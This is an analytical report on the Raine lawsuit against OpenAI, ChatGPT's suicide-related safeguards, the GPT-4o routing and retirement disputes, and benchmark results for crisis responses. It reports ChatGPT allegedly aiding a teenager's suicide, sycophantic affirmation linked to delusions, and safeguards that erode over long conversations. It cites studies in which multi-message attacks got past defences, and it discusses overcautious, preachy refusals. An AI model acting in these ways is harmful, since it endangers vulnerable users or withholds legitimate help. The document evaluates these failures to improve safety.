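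No court has ordered any of the measures the Raines seek, so whatever OpenAI has done about them is voluntary. Their eight demands compare with OpenAI's actions as follows.

| Demand | What OpenAI had done by late August 2026 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory age verification | Introduced age prediction in January 2026 | Proof of age from every user |
| Parental consent and parental controls for minors | Introduced controls in September 2025 and extended them in August 2026 | No sign of a compulsory consent check. Parents must link accounts |
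| Automatic end to conversations about methods | Trained the model to refuse, de-escalate and make crisis referrals | No sign of an automatic end |
| Reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts | Introduced safety notifications for acute distress | Alerts for parents who have not linked an account, and for less acute cases |
| Refusals that no user can get around | Banned such help in the Model Spec, trained the model to refuse and used classifiers to block replies | A guarantee. OpenAI has admitted that its training and classifiers can fail |
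| Prominent warnings about psychological dependency | Added break reminders and began testing models for emotional reliance | No sign of a prominent warning |
| No marketing to minors without safety disclosures | Launched ChatGPT for Teens and published descriptions of its safeguards | Agreement on what counts as adequate disclosure |
| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Set up an advisory council and a physician network | A monitor with the power to check compliance |

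OpenAI has come closest to meeting the Raines' demands about age and parents. But it estimates users' ages, while the Raines want it to verify them, and it alerts only parents who have signed up. It has moved least on the demands for automatically ending conversations and for outside audits. These gaps broadly support the family's view that the changes leave the central design in place, though OpenAI seems to have disagreed with the demand to end conversations rather than neglected it.

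An automatic stop could cut off someone who has confided in ChatGPT at two in the morning and may have nobody else to talk to. The lawyers respond that a shutdown should come with a referral to real help. The complaint describes the stop in two ways, one of which would end more conversations. In their list of requested orders, the lawyers ask for a conversation to end when it turns to methods. In the claim under the Unfair Competition Law, they ask for an automatic end to conversations with "self-harm content", which could include one with a teenager who only wants to talk about having hurt herself. The narrower version is much easier to defend.

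That claim also contains two demands that have drawn less attention. The Raines want OpenAI to delete models and training data built from conversations with Adam and other minors, if it obtained those conversations without proper safeguards, and to adopt controls that let an auditor trace where its data came from. OpenAI does not appear to have done either. Deletion might be the most expensive demand of all, because a developer can't simply remove a few users' conversations from a finished model and may have to retrain it.

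### From OpenAI's motives to the need for law

At first, the family's side publicly said more about OpenAI and its industry than about particular features of ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law Project, which also represents the Raines, issued a press release about the lawsuit in which Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology called Adam's death the inevitable outcome of an industry focused on market dominance. Matthew Raine testified to the US Senate about his son's death in September 2025.

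Edelson and his colleagues judged OpenAI's promises most fully in the amended complaint. They objected that OpenAI had announced further improvements without saying when they would come, and that it had not withdrawn GPT-4o. They criticised Altman most harshly. On 14 October 2025 he had written on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, had since mitigated the serious problems, and could relax the restrictions in most cases. He promised a version with more of what people had liked about GPT-4o and, from December, erotica for verified adults, which OpenAI later shelved. The lawyers called the post a victory lap and denied that OpenAI had mitigated anything, since minors could still use GPT-4o.

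The lawyers also objected to how Altman described the problem. In an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025, he estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. The lawyers say he treated these as people ChatGPT might have saved, whereas it took an active part in Adam's death. Altman's estimate can't settle this, because it doesn't show how the conversations affected the people who died.

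By April 2026, Maria Raine had gone to Sacramento to support two California bills on children's use of chatbots, Wolffe reported in *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*. Raine, a therapist, told a news conference that ChatGPT had known her son was suicidal and had a plan, but "no alarm bells went off" and nobody was notified. She was criticizing the product as Adam had used it, before OpenAI offered alerts to parents.

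She went further before a state Senate committee the same day, saying the family believed that Adam would not have been suicidal if he had never used ChatGPT. The complaint quotes Adam describing much earlier suicidal thoughts, which are hard to reconcile with that belief. The lawsuit does not depend on a claim this broad, but OpenAI's defence could easily attack it.

### The interview of August 2026

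The parents spoke to Darrow of KPIX, the CBS station in San Francisco, for a report published on 26 August 2026, exactly a year after they sued. "It is a different landscape than a year ago," Matthew Raine said. He hoped Adam's death had played some part in that, and added that things were still at an early stage.

This was more generous than his lawyers had been in October, but he did not endorse OpenAI's changes or say whether he meant ChatGPT, the law or public awareness. In the published interview, neither parent assesses parental controls, age prediction or any other feature, or mentions ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched that month. The family's views on particular safeguards are still found only in the amended complaint, which predates most of them.

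Most of Matthew's comments about the product concerned its humanlike manner. He described ChatGPT as agreeable and sycophantic, and said a user can end up in a loop where it justifies unhealthy ideas instead of challenging them. He accepts AI as a tool for research and similar work, but calls AI companionship "a deception at its core" because the software uses the first person and imitates empathy, which he described as "a design choice".

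This objection goes beyond the demand for a refusal rule, because a chatbot could refuse every question about self-harm and still become a lonely teenager's closest confidant. OpenAI has partly addressed it by testing its models for emotional reliance and clarifying how they should relate to teenagers, but it has kept the conversational manner that Matthew objects to. Neither side offered evidence in the interview on whether a plainer style makes users less attached, though this would be fairly easy to test.

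Both parents talked mainly about government when they discussed what should happen next. Matthew called for "true governmental oversight" and said that the states and especially the federal government were moving too slowly. He thinks the main topic in AI should be how chatbots interact with people, ahead of jobs or data centres' energy use. Maria said she had supported bills in New York that passed unanimously. "It should never talk to anyone the way it was talking to Adam," she said, a standard that would cover adults as well as teenagers. She advised parents not to let their children use ChatGPT, because innocent use can go downhill very quickly.

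OpenAI responded in a statement, calling the case heartbreaking and saying it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses in sensitive situations with advice from mental health experts. It said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that its safeguards are designed to identify distress, handle harmful requests and guide people to real-world help. The statement did not address Matthew's objection to simulated empathy or the parents' call for government oversight.

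## The opposite complaint: adults' privacy and freedom

Maria Raine wants ChatGPT never to talk to anyone as it talked to Adam, which would restrict adults as well as teenagers. Many adult users think OpenAI has already gone too far. They complain that it took away a model they relied on and moved their conversations to another without asking. Another objection is that protecting teenagers this way reduces privacy, because it requires estimating everyone's age and sometimes letting a stranger read intimate messages.

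The argument for leaving adults alone is that they can already read a novel about suicide, or tell a friend about a terrible week, without anyone checking their age or replacing the friend with a more cautious one. OpenAI itself says very few users are in danger, so most of the people a safeguard interrupts probably didn't need it.

### GPT-4o's removal and return

The protests began before the Raines sued. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* described users whose loss was mainly professional because the change had broken a workflow. Willison quoted a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay".

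Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Lai concludes that OpenAI turned private grievances into a protest about rights by taking away users' choice of model. That is plausible, but the statistics show only that the two kinds of language tended to appear together, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

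### The dispute over routing

Subscribers using GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT sometimes answered with a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 27 September that ChatGPT was routing conversations on "sensitive and emotional topics" to other models. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had earlier presented routing as a safeguard for acute distress. OpenAI's 2 September post had given acute distress only as an example, so the company hadn't strictly broken its word. But a subscriber could reasonably have expected routing to be limited to crises and not to affect a conversation about a divorce.

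Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn routing off and could not easily see when ChatGPT had switched models. One user complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house. Tom's Guide reported that some subscribers suspected OpenAI of moving them to cheaper models. Cost is an unlikely motive for the original design, since reasoning models use more computing power for each answer, but OpenAI invited the suspicion by switching models without a visible notice.

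OpenAI conceded little. Turley explained that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. In early October, the company began sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant, which answers faster. According to *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (OpenAI, 2025), the change applied to sensitive parts of conversations in which the user had selected a non-reasoning model. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses* shows no change to the rule that users have to ask which model is active.

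OpenAI has a reasonable argument against an off switch. The routing is meant for people in crisis, and those attached to GPT-4o would be among the most likely to turn it off. This doesn't justify the lack of a visible notice, since a notice would leave the safeguard in place. OpenAI may have worried that a notice would sound like an accusation, but it doesn't seem to have said so. It also doesn't appear to have published how many messages it rerouted, or how many of those came from people in distress, so outsiders can't tell how many adults it rerouted for no good reason.

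### The final retirement of GPT-4o

In a livestreamed question session in late October 2025, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users but would stay available to paying adults, at least for now. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced on its website that it would remove GPT-4o on 13 February.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It said it had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. The announcement did not mention safety, but inside the company, officials said they were dropping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished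 by To Vima.

The 0.1 per cent figure also understates demand, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1 per cent could be hundreds of thousands of people.

Some users believe GPT-4o saved their lives. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident, and feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides. But the Human Line Project, a victim-support group, says GPT-4o was involved in most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has compiled. GPT-4o's warmth and readiness to affirm people probably contributed to both the benefits and the delusions.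 These accounts can't establish how often it helped or harmed people, because those with dramatic experiences are more likely to come forward. It is also impossible to know whether a newer model would have helped Estrella as much.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a larger study of the protests, collected 61,846 posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 29 per cent cited users' rights. Routing, safety mechanisms and similar interventions were the main subject of only about 8 per cent of the posts that Wu could interpret. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so they reflect the views of committed protesters. Wu sorted them using GPT-4o mini, a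 smaller relative of the disputed model.

Many protesters said the newer models had lost their empathy. For *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) sent the same scripted messages from 14 emotional conversations to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, and had an AI judge score the replies. GPT-4o averaged 8.7 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.8, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis but more likely to give advice better left to a professional.

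The change users noticed may still have been real. Keeman and Keeman instructed every model to be warm and tested them outside ChatGPT, which removed routing and memory from the comparison. They also limited each conversation to ten messages. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o for a year could lose a great deal that such a test would not detect.

Some users have tried to rebuild GPT-4o themselves, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI withdrew the developer version closest to ChatGPT's GPT-4o on 17 February, but Wu found that developers could still use a November 2024 version. Business customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Home-made versions run outside ChatGPT and lack features such as Trusted Contact, so the retirement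 may have left a few of the most attached users with less protection.

### The promise to treat adults like adults

Altman's post of 14 October 2025, which the Raines' lawyers called a victory lap, largely answered these users. He acknowledged that the restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems" (Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). He promised looser limits, erotica, and a chatbot that would act like a friend for anyone who wanted one. When the plan for erotica drew criticism, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025).

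OpenAI delivered the part about personality by adding new styles and warmth controls. It made less progress on the restrictions, and in January 2026 it was still promising to deal with unnecessary refusals and "overly cautious or preachy responses".

OpenAI never delivered the erotica. It moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes three problems besides the advisers' objections. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. OpenAI's age prediction had an error rate of about 10 per cent in internal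 tests. Some investors also asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little profit.

OpenAI said it would first study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and there has been no public sign of a launch since. OpenAI never withdrew its view that adults should have the choice, but it couldn't make the feature work safely, and its investors doubted that it was worth the trouble.

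### Age checks and private messages

Adults who want both more freedom and more privacy face a conflict, because the more OpenAI allows adults to do, the more it needs to know who is an adult. If the system mistakes a 40-year-old for a teenager, that person must either prove their age or accept the rules for teenagers.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues against laws that would require age checks for all users. The Raines are asking the court for something close to such a requirement. Ambrose objects that these checks burden adults and make chatbot companies collect more personal data. Ambrose would instead let parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for that signal, and adults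 would not have to prove their age.

This would be much better for adults' privacy, but it would miss teenagers whose parents never set the flag, which is the same gap the Raines see in parental controls. Ambrose does want chatbots to have safeguards, and lists children's conversations about suicide among the problems lawmakers should address.

Human review is a separate worry that no age check would settle. Altman has compared conversations with ChatGPT to those with a doctor, but patients usually know who will hear what they say, while ChatGPT users can't choose who reads a flagged conversation. The locked chats that OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026 hide selected conversations behind a PIN or the device's own authentication. This protects users from a partner who picks up the phone, but it doesn't protect them from OpenAI, because the data retention settings stay the same.

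### Would people say less?

The clinical form of the complaint is that monitoring could make distress harder for OpenAI's software to detect. People who expect ChatGPT to report or lecture them may hide how bad things are. Some might stop talking to it altogether and lose the only place where they had spoken about their distress.

Research on therapy supports this argument. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients in which 70 per cent of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences, mainly being sent to hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. Wanting to avoid hospital was also the most prominent reason for concealment in the TikTok posts analysed in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*. Young people aged 16 to 25 raised loss of privacy as a barrier in focus groups,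 according to *Recognising and Responding to Suicide-Risk Factors in Primary Care*.

People can also disclose only part of the truth. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist about the thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. This kind of omission would be especially hard for a classifier to detect, because its only evidence is the person's words.

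Other evidence suggests that fear of consequences doesn't silence most people. Brausch, Kalgren and Howd (2024), in *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors*, found that 75 per cent of 100 adolescent hospital inpatients had told someone about suicidal thoughts. But teenagers often reach a hospital because they told someone, so the figure is probably too high for teenagers in general. Spears, Shin and Cha (2025), in *Characterizing Silence*, note that teenagers who tell nobody may also not volunteer for research. Their study recruited 154 adolescents without requiring a parent's consent.

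All of these studies concern what people tell clinicians, relatives or friends. None tested a chatbot or a helpline. A clinician may be able to have someone admitted to hospital, whereas an adult using ChatGPT is more likely to be switched to a different model or given a helpline number. The Trusted Contact feature alerts only a person the user has named. Adults who know this should be less afraid. A teenager with a linked account has more reason to hold back, since the parent who gets the alert may be the person they are hiding things from. The research on hospitalization also can't show whether people say less because a chatbot sounds preachy.

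Adam's parents say that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts and that nobody who could have stepped in found out. By their account, being able to speak freely did not get him help, which is a reason not to rely on openness alone.

Some therapists try to reduce clients' fear of speaking openly without giving up the power to intervene. In *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, clinicians who treat military-affiliated clients say they tell clients in advance when they would recommend hospital, and explain that suicidal thoughts alone don't necessarily lead there. OpenAI could similarly tell users, before they confide in ChatGPT, what would trigger a switch of model, a human review or an alert. It could test the effect by showing this explanation to a randomly chosen group and comparing how openly they and other users write about distress. No such test appears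 to be public.

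## Does ChatGPT now answer people in crisis more safely?

In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT has become much better at withholding dangerous information from people who show signs of suicidal thinking. Outside tests from 2026 also found that leading models mostly avoid harmful answers when the danger is plain. But the models still miss subtler signs and often leave out part of the practical help clinicians want to see. No public evidence shows whether users have come to less harm.

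### From a warning sign to a reply

When a user writes that there is no reason to go on, the model may detect the danger, and separate software may flag the message. In October 2025 OpenAI said it tolerates some false alarms because it would otherwise miss too many of the rare dangerous conversations.

Chatbots recognise extremes of danger more reliably than the degrees in between. In the RAND test of August 2025, researchers asked all three chatbots each question 100 times. According to HealthDay, ChatGPT always gave a direct answer to the lowest-risk questions and never to the highest-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish the intermediate levels of risk. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often high-risk and very low-risk questions got a direct answer.

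If the software detects acute distress, ChatGPT can switch the conversation to another model. OpenAI originally planned to use a reasoning model for this. When it announced that plan, ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a quick chat model and a slower reasoning model, depending on the conversation. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to reason through written safety rules before they answer. This should make them more likely to take into account, for example, that an innocent-looking question comes after an hour of despair.

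The change to the faster GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 also affected safety. OpenAI tested both models on difficult prompts and in November 2025 published the percentage of each model's replies that contained nothing its policies forbid.

| Subject of the test | GPT-5 reasoning model | GPT-5 Instant, October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, stated intention | 95.9 | 89.3 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 97.9 | 94.3 |
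| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 46.6 | 94.4 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 81.2 | 98.6 |

By choosing GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI gave up some safety on self-harm to gain much more for users who showed signs of delusions or mania. It could have used a different model for each type of danger, but some people are both suicidal and delusional, and reasoning models reply more slowly, which is a drawback in a crisis. The gap had narrowed by December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. On self-harm, the reasoning version scored 96.3 per cent and the instant version 93.8, so OpenAI's original plan still looked slightly safer for someone who is suicidal. On delusions and mania, the reasoning version scored 91.5 per cent and the instant version 99.5.

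Older training taught models to either refuse a request or answer it in full. Someone in distress could therefore get no help, or get everything they asked for if the model misjudged the request as harmless. Safe completion also allows a partial answer. If a grieving user wants to write about a relative's suicide, the model can help with the grief and the writing but leave out any detail of the method.

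There is a clinical argument for giving a partial answer instead of refusing. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that a chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may make that person feel abandoned and less willing to seek help. But a partial answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake than a refusal does.

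The reply should also include a crisis referral. Because the model writes this itself, the referral may give the number of a crisis line or only suggest talking to someone, and either way the user still has to act on it.

Some of these protections still apply when ChatGPT misses a warning sign. It should still refuse a direct request for a method, because by default it should not give that information to anyone.

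### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation grew, but gave little explanation. Part of the reason is probably that a model writes each reply as a continuation of everything that came before. At the start of a chat, its training is the main influence on the answer. Two hundred messages later, the tone of the conversation and the model's own earlier replies also influence it. If those replies were warm and agreeable, another agreeable reply becomes more likely. If the model has already bent a rule, it becomes more likely to do so again, because the conversation now contains an example.

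Research on other subjects has found similar problems. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites studies in which models gave in to users who kept pressing a view, and in which attackers got past defences against single-message attacks by spreading a forbidden request over several messages. In another study it cites, models did 39 per cent worse on average on ordinary tasks when users gave the instructions bit by bit. That suggests models are generally worse at putting together information from many messages, and that the problem isn't confined to safety training.

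Long use would be risky even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a model handles 99 out of 100 dangerous messages well, however long the conversation lasts. The chance that it handles 100 such messages without failing is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because real failures probably come in clusters. Still, a failure rate that looks tiny in a test of single questions can matter a great deal for someone who writes about suicide every day. This cumulative risk also helps explain why *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that a safe first reply did not reliably predict a model's later behaviour.

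Starting a new chat removes the tone that built up in the old one, but it may also remove the warning signs. A user might say on Monday that they want to die, then on Thursday, in a new chat, ask a question that would seem ordinary from anyone else.

OpenAI designed safety summaries to close this gap. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier danger. If a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, ChatGPT can take the note into account and might withhold details it would normally give, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI says it doesn't use the notes to personalise ordinary chats.

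In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a false summary could make ChatGPT treat a healthy person as suicidal in later chats. A summary also can't help if the system missed the danger.

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT had already stored personal details about him, including his age, but was no more careful as a result. So the more important change may be that OpenAI also trained the model to act on what the summaries contain.

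### OpenAI's results of October 2025

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and it published test results on 27 October. In the largest test on suicide and self-harm, an automated grader checked the model's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of them, compared with 77 per cent for the August version of GPT-5.

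The improvement looks larger when expressed in failures, which fell from 23 to 9 per cent of hard cases. That is a drop of 14 percentage points, or about 61 per cent. The new model still failed in roughly one hard case in eleven.

OpenAI also estimated that inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by 65 per cent in real use. This is a more relevant measure, but it depends on OpenAI's software recognising which conversations are about suicide. Bad replies in conversations it misses are unlikely to enter the estimate, whether they came before or after the update.

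Psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model Adam used. Across 630 replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found that the new model gave 52 per cent fewer undesired answers. OpenAI did not give either model's rate of undesired answers, so the rate could have fallen from 40 to 19 per cent or from 10 to 5, which would leave users with very different levels of risk.

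The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so no model could satisfy all of them. Those figures overstate how closely their judgments matched, because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who each approved 80 per cent of replies at random would agree 68 per cent of the time. OpenAI called the agreement fair and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree about the best response.

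OpenAI built a new test for long conversations from realistic scenarios that it expected to cause failures. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable, and reported that the October version was safer than the earlier one and held up better as conversations grew. This result is the most relevant to the Raine case, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether OpenAI counted replies or whole conversations. If it counted replies, a 5 per cent failure rate would give a user who sent 14 dangerous messages a better than even chance of getting at least one bad reply, assuming each failure was independent of the others.

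OpenAI also wrote the standard used in all these tests. If that standard is wrong, a model could follow it more closely without helping anyone more. The Raines, for instance, would object to some replies that OpenAI counts as good.

OpenAI built its difficult test sets around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. As OpenAI points out, this makes the failure rates much higher than they would be in ordinary use. It may also exaggerate the improvement, because a new model that was no better overall could beat the old one on such a set by making its mistakes in different conversations. The clinicians' ratings and the estimate from real use make it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement.

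Most importantly, OpenAI measured ChatGPT's replies, not what happened to users afterwards. It did not report how many called a helpline, told a friend or hurt themselves. These outcomes would be hard to study, and following up with users would raise privacy problems. But without that data, the results can show only that ChatGPT's answers moved closer to what OpenAI considers a good answer.

### The gains of May 2026

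In May 2026 OpenAI reported that safe responses had improved in situations where the danger became clear only gradually. By its figures, they improved by 50 per cent in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39 per cent on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model. For harm to others, the gains were 16 per cent in single conversations and 52 per cent across separate ones.

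OpenAI did not state the baseline for any of these figures, but we can calculate an upper limit. If the share of safe responses in long test conversations about self-harm grew by half, it was at most 67 per cent before, because one and a half times anything higher is more than 100. If OpenAI meant a rise of 50 percentage points, the share started at 50 per cent or less. On either reading, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these conversations. The earlier rate could have been better only if OpenAI meant that failures fell by half, which is a less natural reading of its words. The same calculation for separate conversations gives a starting point of at most 72 per cent.

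That seems at odds with the 95 per cent reliability of October 2025, probably because OpenAI tested different things. In the October test, users asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The May test measured whether ChatGPT could recognise that earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request. ChatGPT could have become reliable at refusing open requests while remaining poor at understanding veiled ones. The October result would then have been accurate but too narrow to show that OpenAI had fixed the problem in long conversations.

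### Self-harm scores in later system cards

OpenAI publishes a system card with most major releases, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. The cards usually include a self-harm score, the percentage of replies to difficult prompts that comply with OpenAI's content policies.

| Published | Models | Self-harm score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August to October version | Stated intention: 87.4 to 93.3. Instructions: 80.5 to 89.0 |
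| November 2025 | The same two versions | Stated intention: 89.3 for both. Instructions: 85.8 to 94.3 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant | 92.5 to 93.8 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, original to June 2026 version | 84.4 to 93.7 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna | 93.4 and 93.2 |

These scores can change substantially within weeks. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the update had cut failures with users who stated an intention to harm themselves by almost half, but in the November results the same two versions of GPT-5 tied in that category. The improvement on self-harm instructions was 8.5 percentage points in both sets of results. There is therefore good evidence that the October update made ChatGPT less likely to give out such instructions, but much weaker evidence that it improved replies to people who said they intended to hurt themselves.

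OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards can't be treated as a single trend, because it keeps changing the prompts and the grading. Comparing the scores directly would make it look as if ChatGPT became much less safe between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

Comparisons within one card are more useful. In the table that OpenAI published in August 2026, the original version of GPT-5.5 Instant failed 15.6 per cent of the hard self-harm prompts. The failure rate fell to 12.5 per cent after an update in May and 6.3 per cent after another in June. The total reduction, about 60 per cent, is similar to the one OpenAI reported in October 2025. GPT-5.6's small differences from the June version were not statistically significant. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.1 had scored lower than its predecessor on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

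Luna became the default model for free users in August, and paying subscribers could use Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported tests that came closer to the situations the company's earlier tests had covered badly. They used conversations in which no single message revealed that the user might be in danger, but the whole conversation could. Astra made significant gains in all of these tests, both with and without a safeguard that gathers safety signals from several chats. On the standard benchmarks, it did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also improved on self-harm in tests designed for users under 18, although its largest gains there were on other subjects.

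OpenAI ran the standard benchmarks on the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that ChatGPT adds, so the product may do better than these scores. Astra's card also does not cover the latest models, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists newer ones and a 29 October update to GPT-6 Luna.

### The outside comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5

By contrast, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harms, found that the first version of GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful replies than GPT-4o, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The Center put 120 prompts on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to both models and published the results in October 2025. It argued that safe completion was worse at preventing unsafe answers than the older refusals, and urged EU regulators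 to intervene.

The finding conflicts with OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, says the comparison used the version of GPT-5 launched in August, so the results don't show how ChatGPT behaved after the October update, let alone how it behaves now.

The most striking figure also needs careful interpretation. Quinn's headline, *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, suggests that GPT-5 almost always encouraged users to continue the conversation. This is alarming when it follows a reply containing dangerous details, but OpenAI wants ChatGPT to invite people to keep talking after a safe reply. The Center accuses OpenAI of sacrificing safety for engagement, which is also at issue in the company's dispute with the Raines.

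OpenAI's own figures give the Center some indirect support. The October version of GPT-5 failed 9 per cent of the automated self-harm test, and clinicians found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from it than from GPT-4o. If that reduction also applied to the automated test, GPT-4o would have failed about 19 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because the clinicians and the automated grader judged different conversations, but it fits the possibility that GPT-5 was at first slightly worse than GPT-4o on suicide and self-harm and became better in October.

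*Between Help and Harm* (2025), by contrast, found fewer harmful replies from the newer of two models. It sorted more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public sources into six kinds of crisis and rated the models' replies on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. The small model gpt-5-nano gave very few harmful replies, while gpt-4o-mini gave markedly more. Neither was ChatGPT's default model, so the result doesn't refute the Center's finding, but it makes it harder to blame the whole GPT-5 generation or its training method. A fairer test of safe completion would compare two versions of one model that differ only in that part of their training.

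### Outside tests of longer conversations

Mpathic, a Seattle company, tested six leading models in 300 role plays about suicide, each with 10 to 15 turns. Fifty licensed clinicians designed the role plays. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses, although Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for safety and helpfulness. Almost all the models had trouble with subtler signs of risk, and their advice tended to get worse in long conversations. The models did less well on eating disorders, where users may present a dangerous diet as discipline or fitness.

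Leading AI developers pay Mpathic for advice on improving their models, a commercial interest that could make it lenient with its customers or eager to find problems it can help fix. But its result for GPT-5.2 agrees with OpenAI's own tests, which also found that the model seldom says anything dangerous.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed outside test, looks at what else a reply should contain. It tested 25 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. The researchers work or worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI systems. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations and prepared a checklist for each, with 6,901 criteria in total. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each reply met its criteria. On a sample, these judges agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians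 agreed with one another.

The typical model avoided harmful content in 94.5 per cent of cases and moralising in 98.2 per cent. It met only 70.3 per cent of the criteria for offering practical resources, such as naming the right crisis service, and 46 per cent of those for calming the situation. OpenAI's self-harm scores mostly measure whether a reply breaks a rule, so a model can score well without doing much of what a clinician would want.

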